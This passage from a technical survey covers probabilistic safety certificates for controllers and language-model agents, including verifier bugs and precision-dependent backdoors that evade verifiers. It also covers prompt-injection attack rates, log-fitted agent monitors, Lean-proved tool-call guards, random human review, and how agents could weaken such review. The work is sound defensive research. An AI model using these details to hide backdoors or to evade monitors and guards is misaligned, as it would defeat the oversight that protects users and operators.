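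The claim is false, as So, Clark and Fan showed in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (2023). Their counterexample is Brownian motion without drift, where the safe set is x ≥ 0 and h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is 0, which is at least −x for every positive x, so the condition holds. But from x = 1, Brownian motion drops below 0 within one unit of time with probability 0.32, and eventually with probability 1.

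The original proof split time at the moments when h crossed a small level, and used induction to prove a bound on each stretch between crossings. This proves the bound for all time only if the stretches together cover all time. But once Brownian motion touches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any interval that follows, however short, so the induction cannot extend the bound beyond the first touch. Five later papers cited by So and colleagues had used the guarantee.

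They also give a corrected condition, which requires the drift away from danger to grow roughly like σ²/h near the boundary, where σ is the strength of the noise in h. A motor's force is limited, so a real controller can't meet this condition unless the noise fades at the boundary. With constant noise, a drift of 1/√h also grows without limit near the boundary, but too slowly, and the state still leaves the safe set with positive probability.

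A certificate is therefore suspect if it gives a probability of exactly 1 that a system stays safe over unlimited time, even though noise can carry the system out of the safe region. An assessor can also try the rule on a small system with a known answer. In the continuous-time version of the one-neuron drone, h(x) = 20 − x rises at an average rate of π(x), so the false rule certifies that the drone never reaches 20. Solving the equations directly shows that a drone starting at x = 10 reaches 20 with a probability of about 0.7%.

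### Rounding and faulty verifiers

Proofs about networks usually treat weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. Mallik and Žikelić's certificate 0.5u₁ − 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴s, for a walk with an unknown constant, doesn't fall in 32-bit arithmetic because the second term is too small to change the result.

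A certificate can be wrong because of an error in the verifier or in the deployed policy. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on 26 networks trained with 206 planted counterexamples that standard attacks fail to find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in the well-known verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The paper also describes a 2023 competition in which Marabou reported proofs for every instance of one benchmark, but the result turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

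The competition has since become stricter. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers now check counterexamples against the original constraints. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main instances with one result marked incorrect, while NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results and nnenum had 58. The incorrect results include missing counterexamples, so not all of them are false proofs.

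Even a perfect verifier can be wrong about the deployed network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid backdoors in a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on how the computer did the arithmetic. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Other versions depended on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The accuracy of one of these rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics card when the batch size changed from 1 to 10. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the order-based ones.

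A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates for a network that runs in floating point. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier for image classifiers that computes with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Murray searched for false certificates and found none for normally trained networks at the usual size of image change. Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in a network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. Accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false.

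Most current tools ignore rounding error. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV all assume that both the network and the tool itself compute in real arithmetic. PyRAT rounds its own intervals safely. Murray's method adds a separate bound on the network's rounding error. With 32-bit networks, it kept at least 98.3% of the verified accuracy on four of five image models and 76.6% on the fifth. With 64-bit networks, the extra bound did not reduce verified accuracy. Another option is to analyse the code that runs the network, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that software verifiers scale poorly to large networks.

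Rounding error is probably easy to handle for a control policy. The certifier can prove the expected decrease for every action within some δ of the ideal output, then show that the rounding error is at most δ. For the one-neuron policy, δ = 10⁻⁶ lowers the guaranteed decrease only from 0.5 to 0.499999. Control networks are small, so running them in 64-bit arithmetic should also be practical. Huge weights that nearly cancel, or a decrease margin close to the rounding error, are reasons for an assessor to be suspicious.

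### Assumptions that nobody proved

A false supporting invariant can make almost any claim provable. Suppose someone declares without proof that the one-neuron loop never leaves the integers from −1 to 19. The unsafe states are then outside the invariant, so V = 0 meets every remaining safety condition and the certificate implies that failure is impossible. Checking one step exposes the error, because the state moves from 19 to 20 with probability ½. Published papers make assumptions of this type openly. For example, Lechner and colleagues assumed in their stability proofs that the system never leaves its target region once it gets there. An assessor should look for a proof of the invariant itself as well as of the conditions checked on it.

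Bounded noise is another common assumption, and logarithmic certificates with failure bounds of one in a million rely on it. If the real noise follows a bell curve and the certifier cuts it off at three standard deviations, each draw has a 0.27% probability of falling outside the range the proof covers. Over 1,000 draws, the probability that at least one falls outside is 93%. A cut-off at six standard deviations reduces this to about two in a million, which is still twice the certified failure bound. The certifier has to add this probability to the bound. Without a time limit, the probability grows towards 1, so the certifier also needs a bound on the expected length of a run.

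The region may also be unbounded. Most neural certificates are checked only on a box, and Gaussian noise can carry the state out of any box in one step. The simplest sound treatment is to count every exit as a failure. Unbounded regions also cause problems for certificates written as formulas. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) points out that some published conditions require a bounded function, and no nonconstant polynomial is bounded on an unbounded safe set.

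### Harms outside the specification

There seems to be no published case of a certified policy causing a harm that its specification left out. This is weak reassurance, because few certified policies have been used outside the laboratory.

But the gap is easy to produce. *The Treachery of Certificates* (Neustroev, 2026), a talk on continuous-time certificates, points out that the conditions place no limit on V after the run reaches the target. The same is true of the drone's reach-avoid certificate. If nobody switches the controller off after touchdown, the loop keeps running. A long enough streak of upward gusts is always possible, so the drone eventually reaches x ≥ 20 with probability 1. The certificate remains valid because it covers only the time before landing.

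Some harms can't appear in the proof because the state doesn't represent them. The drone's state is its distance from the pad, so no function of that state can express whether someone is standing on the pad. An assessor can look for such omissions by listing the possible harms before reading the specification, then checking whether each one is represented by a variable and an unsafe set.

### What an independent check would take

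Neural network verifiers are large programs tuned for speed, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes proving them correct as generally intractable. Instead, the verifier can output a proof that a much smaller program can check.

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. To prove that none exists, Marabou outputs a tree. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes each branching point as a case split, such as a neuron being on or off, and each leaf as having a list of numbers that proves its linear constraints contradict one another. These numbers play the same role as the Farkas multipliers in template synthesis. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores them as fractions, so a checker can confirm them exactly without trusting the solver. The proof can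 be very large, because the number of splits can be exponential in the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025).

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first proof checker for network verification that has itself been proved correct and notes that tools giving probabilistic guarantees still lack anything similar. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition.

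For a neural supermartingale, the file would have to contain the weights of both networks, the dynamics, the noise cells with their probabilities, the invariant, the specification and the final list of state cells. Neustroev stresses that the proof depends not only on V but also on the dynamics, on what is known at each time, and on a rule for when to stop the process. With this information, the checker needs only one pass over the cells, with no training or search. It should use outward rounding, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value always stays between them.

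Exact fractions would also work but can be far slower. In Murray's experiments, computing the constants for one image network took tens of hours with exact fractions and 19.5 seconds with a 64-bit computation that tracked rounding error. The bounds from the two methods agreed to about ten digits.

### Proof rules in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq

The checker confirms the conditions, but someone still has to prove that those conditions imply the claimed probability. Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq can check that proof. Any of them would have rejected the induction in the 2020 barrier paper, because nobody could have proved that the stretches of time it uses cover all of time.

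Expectation transformers have the longest record here. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) formalised McIver and Morgan's calculus in Isabelle, after an earlier version by Hurd and colleagues in the HOL4 system. Two papers from 2026 went further, both using Lean:

- *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) verified all its theorems, including its rules for upper and lower bounds on loops.
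- *Countable Nondeterminism in Weighted Programming with an Application to Mechanized Foundations* (2026) reports the first machine-checked soundness proof for a calculus that combines unbounded loops, user-defined rewards and an opponent with countably many choices.

The nonnegative safety rule and the ranking supermartingale rule are both forms of Park induction, so a formal proof of Park induction covers most of what both rules need. A certifier must still check that the formalised language allows the system's noise. The Isabelle-verified checker from Chatterjee and colleagues is ready to use for finite-state Markov decision processes. There seems to be no published formal proof for reach-avoid supermartingales, Streett supermartingales or stochastic invariants. In June 2026, Neustroev still listed as an open question the right way to formalise the step from the function V to the random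 process.

AI has probably greatly reduced the work of writing machine-checked proofs, although none of these papers measures the hours saved. Murray, the paper's only author, developed its Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, then audited the definitions, the axioms and the main theorem statements. A language model also helped to write the Lean proofs for *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs*, and writing them uncovered subtle edge cases. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) uses language models to propose, formalise and prove running-time bounds in Lean. The soundness argument for a reach-avoid supermartingale takes one paragraph on paper, so it looks easy to formalise next.

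People still have to read the formal statements. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) separates writing a Lean statement that captures the intended meaning from proving it, and Lean can check only the proof. For example, the drift theorem in *Agentic Algorithm Design* gives the familiar bound V(s₀)/ε on the expected time, but it assumes that the expected time is finite. The theorem is correct, but using it to prove that a loop ends would be circular. The program that applies a theorem can also be wrong. Murray's proofs are in Rocq, but the certifier that produces the results is unverified Python.

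### Questions for an assessor

- Which theorem turns V into the claimed probability, who has checked its proof, and does it give the right answer on a small system that can be solved exactly?
- Does the certificate cover exactly the weights that will be deployed, or a version from before or after retraining?
- On what hardware and at what precision will the policy run, and is the smallest decrease margin larger than the possible rounding error?
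- Where is the proof of the supporting invariant, and how does the bound count runs that leave the checked region?
- How likely is noise outside the assumed range over a whole run, and does the bound include it?
- Which starting states and what length of operation does the claim cover, and what happens after the target is reached?
- Which known harms have no variable in the model?
- Can an outsider repeat the check with a separate program, using only the files supplied?

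## What would be needed for language-model agents

So far, every certified policy has been a small network, usually one that steers something physical. Many of the agents that companies now deploy are large language models. These read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and act by calling tools, for example to search a database, send an email or issue a refund. Written as a program, such an agent is still a loop with random draws:

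```
c := the instructions and the user's request
while the task is not finished:
    a := a random output of the model, given c
    r := the response from the tool, website or user
    c := c followed by a and r
```

The growing text c is called the context. The earlier definitions all apply to this loop, so in principle a certifier could look for a supermartingale. That would require a state space, transition probabilities, a specification, and a function whose expected change the certifier can bound at every state.

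### The ingredients of a certificate

The state consists of the context and everything the tools can reach, such as files, customer records and other people's websites. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even a ten-token context has about 10⁴⁷ possible values, and real contexts run to many thousands of tokens. Dividing contexts into cells is unlikely to help. Cells work for the drone because nearby states need almost the same action, but adding the word "not" to a text can reverse the right action. Part of the state is also hidden, including what the user really wants.

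The transition probabilities are only partly available. Anyone with the weights can compute the probability of each next token, but nobody has a formula for what a customer or a website will write. Some of that text may be prompt injection, written by an attacker to misdirect the agent. The sound approach is to assume that an opponent chooses every response, but then the bound has to hold for the worst possible text. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five unguarded models from the Qwen family, and indirect attacks, which reach the agent through tool outputs, succeeded 22.3% of the time. A fixed set of test attacks gives only a lower limit on what the worst text could do.

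Some specifications are easy to write. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes models whose states record the agent's task, memory and past tool calls, so safety properties can refer to simple facts, such as whether the user has logged in or personal data has leaked. A rule against misleading the user is harder to specify because it depends on what the user believes, which no variable in such a model represents.

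The last requirement is a function V that the certifier can bound over all contexts. The largest policies that Badings and colleagues certified had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. With two inputs and one output, such a network has 33,537 parameters. The smallest model in Sankar and colleagues' tests has 0.8 billion, about 24,000 times as many, and the largest has 27 billion, about 800,000 times as many. The inputs are probably a harder problem than the number of parameters, because complete proofs for neural certificates have handled systems with at most five state variables, while a verifier for a language model would have to cover every possible text.

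### Fitting a small model to an agent's logs

One way to avoid the network is to record the agent's behaviour and fit a small Markov chain to it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, do this in five steps:

1. choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen";
2. record runs of the agent, and reduce each one to a sequence of these facts;
3. count how often each combination follows each other one, add 1 to the count of every transition that is physically possible, and convert the counts to probabilities;
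4. have PRISM compute the probability of staying safe from each combination;
5. while the agent works, intervene whenever this probability falls below a threshold θ.

The results of the fourth step form a certificate for the fitted chain. Suppose an office agent finishes its task with probability 0.10 at each step, opens a private document with probability 0.02, and otherwise continues. Once it has opened a document, it finishes with probability 0.15 and leaks the contents with probability 0.01 at each step. The probability of a leak is 0.01/0.16 = 0.0625 after opening a document, and (0.02/0.12) × 0.0625 ≈ 0.0104 from the start. Together with values of 1 for a leak and 0 for a finished task, these probabilities satisfy the nonnegative safety rule. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses closed-form solutions of this kind, which take less than a microsecond per decision, compared with 5 to 28 milliseconds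 for Wang and colleagues' method.

The certificate is only as accurate as the fitted probabilities. If an attacker plants instructions in the private documents that raise the probability of a leak to 0.5 per step, the overall risk rises to 0.128, about twelve times the fitted value. Logs from a period without attacks would not show this increase.

Wang and colleagues tested their monitor on a household agent in a simulator, with GPT-4o mini choosing the actions. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

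| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting looks safe largely because the agent completes so few tasks. Stopping at θ = 0.9 gave 0.25 unsafe runs per completed task, warnings gave 0.29, and running without a monitor gave 0.68. Warnings therefore seem better unless a single unsafe run would be very harmful.

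The theorem behind the method guarantees that the fitted chain's probability of staying safe is within ε of the true chain's, with probability at least 1 − δ over the recorded runs. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs each. Wang and colleagues used 30, which they say is too few for certification. If none of 30 runs failed, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure probability would still extend to 11.6%. An error of 0.1 is also far too large to prove that a risk is below 1%.

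Even with more runs, the theorem would still assume that the agent's next step depends only on the chosen facts, whereas a language model's next step depends on the whole context. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover errors from a poor choice of facts. The monitor also changes the agent by adding warnings to its prompt, but the chain was fitted to runs without those warnings. The method is useful as an early-warning system, but its output should not count as a certificate of the agent.

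### Proving the guard instead of the model

A guard like the one that limited the drone's actions also works for language models, and the proof does not depend on their size. In Sankar and colleagues' system, LeanGuard, a program intercepts each tool call before it runs and checks it against a policy written in Lean. It allows the call exactly when

- at least one rule permits this kind of call;
- every requirement that applies is met;
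- no applicable prohibition rules the call out;
- every check runs without an error.

The rules can refer to the past, for example by requiring an agent to look up a booking before cancelling it. The guard takes its facts from the company's database and its own log, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by writing that the customer has agreed. The policies for retail, airline and telecom customer service contain 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean.

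Sankar and colleagues proved that every call the guard allows satisfies the policy's formal meaning in temporal logic, for every policy and every situation. If the guard's facts match reality and every call with consequences passes through the guard, the agent cannot take an action the policy forbids. The theorem contains no probabilities and holds for any language model.

The guard was tested on τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers, and on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. When feedback is enabled, the guard sends the agent the rule that the agent broke.

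| Measure | No guard | Guard | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench: episodes judged to break the written policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | not tested | 12.5% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | not tested | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | not tested | 3.8% |

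On τ²-bench, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and guarded agents carried out none. A language model acting as judge still found violations of the written policy in about 6% of guarded episodes. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, but the Lean rules also cover only the part of the written policy that checking tool calls can enforce. The attacks that still succeeded on DTap must have used calls that the policy allows, or no calls at all.

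Performance on ordinary tasks fell a little on τ²-bench and a great deal on DTap. In the DTap tests, the agent had permission to read data but not change it, so it failed most tasks that required a change.

*VeriGuard* (2025) uses a language model to write the guard's code and formal constraints, then proves that the code meets those constraints. As *NOMOS* (2026) points out, a language model still translates the agent's data into the code's inputs while the agent is running. The proof does not cover mistakes in that translation. *NOMOS* compiles written policies into verified checks on tool calls, but leaves out rules about what an agent may say.

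A policy can also be wrong even if the guard enforces it perfectly. *Tether* (2026) addresses this by proving properties of the policy, for instance that secret data never reaches the agent's context. A language model tries to write a Lean proof by induction over runs of any length, or proposes a run that violates the property. A proved property is similar to a supporting invariant.

The supermartingale methods become useful again if the guard makes random choices of its own. Suppose it sends each sensitive call to a human reviewer with probability 0.2, and the reviewer ends the session on seeing a harmful one. Let k be the number of harmful calls carried out so far, and let

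V(k) = 0.8^(10 − k)

while the session runs and 0 once the reviewer has ended it. If the agent attempts another harmful call, the expected next value is 0.8·V(k + 1) + 0.2·0 = V(k), and a harmless call leaves V unchanged. V is therefore a supermartingale whatever the model does, and the probability of ten harmful calls in one session is at most 0.8¹⁰, about 0.107. If the reviewer recognises only 90% of harmful calls, the bound rises to 0.82¹⁰, about 0.137, provided that the agent can't make its harmful calls harder to recognise. It also must not be able to predict which calls the guard will send for review. This is a weak bound, since one harmful call may be enough to cause serious damage, but it requires no analysis of the network.

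### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, which is far more than a guard on tool calls provides. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components:

- a world model, which describes all the possible effects of the system that matter for safety, and preferably includes too many rather than too few;
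- a safety specification, which states the property that the system should have;
- a verifier, which provides the guarantee that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

A certified drone policy already seems to fit this definition. The world model is the dynamics and the noise, the specification is a reach-avoid property, and the verifier checks the supermartingale. The dispute is whether anyone can supply these components for systems that deal with people, biology or the open internet.

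Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults in the Perseverance Mars lander. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk on Mars missions, and about half of all missions have failed. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, a simulation would have to cover a body with 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting state precisely enough.

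Several replies say that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the proposal makes. Martínez Suñé, who now works on the UK programme described below, answers that the approach requires a quantified limit on risk, not a failure rate of zero. A commenter on Dickson's post notes that one of the original proposals was for something narrower, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. That requires a list of pathogens and a proof about a machine, but no simulation of a human body. Steve Omohundro, whose work Dickson criticises, commented on the post that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved, instead of trying to verify existing ones. The guard on tool calls is a good example.

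Another commenter there objected that such proofs protect a system from the outside world but don't stop it from causing harm there. For example, an agent might send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. A proof that rules this out would need a model of every server the agent might contact. The objection also applies to guards, because each request may satisfy every rule.

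Omohundro also passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which it now does. Automated proving helps with the verifier, but not much with the world model or the specification. Learned world models don't obviously solve this problem either. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that a model can predict accurately and still be unsafe to rely on, because errors in its observations, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning models that people can analyse formally, and cites work that measures how far a learned abstraction is from its environment. The proposal is a research plan and doesn't yet provide a tool that a certifier could use.

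*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answers Dickson and a similar talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. The post presents the approach as suited to AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology and so may be unsafe to talk to directly. In the discussion of the post, one critic asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes everything people might do. A model that allows people to do anything is sound, but almost nothing can be proved from it. The critics have the better case on this point, because nobody in these exchanges offers a model of human behaviour that is both sound and precise enough to be useful.

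Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour also has theoretical limits, partly because even a simplified form of checking an AI's own meaning is NP-complete. That result alone is not decisive, because verifiers routinely solve NP-hard problems about small networks.

The two sides largely agree about software. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified tools, but doesn't accept this as a substitute for other safety work. A commenter in another discussion of the reply considers most of the plan impractical but thinks the part about software security is worth saving.

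### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas may be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

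The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million award for developing specialised machine learning. David Dalrymple, then the director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. The money went to an open-source toolkit for formal models and proofs. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme with Dalrymple as technical adviser, adds in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

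The practical work now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA dropped the next funding round for physical applications such as energy networks, although existing projects will run to their planned end. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure, and one aim is to contain AI agents. ARIA is also inviting more teams, through a rolling call, to build components with machine-checked security properties, and a separate team will then attack those components. ARIA attributes the change to rapid AI progress and urgent cyber threats, not to the critics' arguments, but the programme has moved towards the area where both sides expect proofs to work.

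Ammann lists reach-avoid supermartingales among the certificates that the toolkit's modelling language should be able to express. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists two related theory projects as active. Mirco Giacobbe's project is on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, and Alessandro Abate's, called SAINT, is on the formal certification of AI agents in the world. No one seems to have published a supermartingale certificate yet for a closed loop that contains a large language model.
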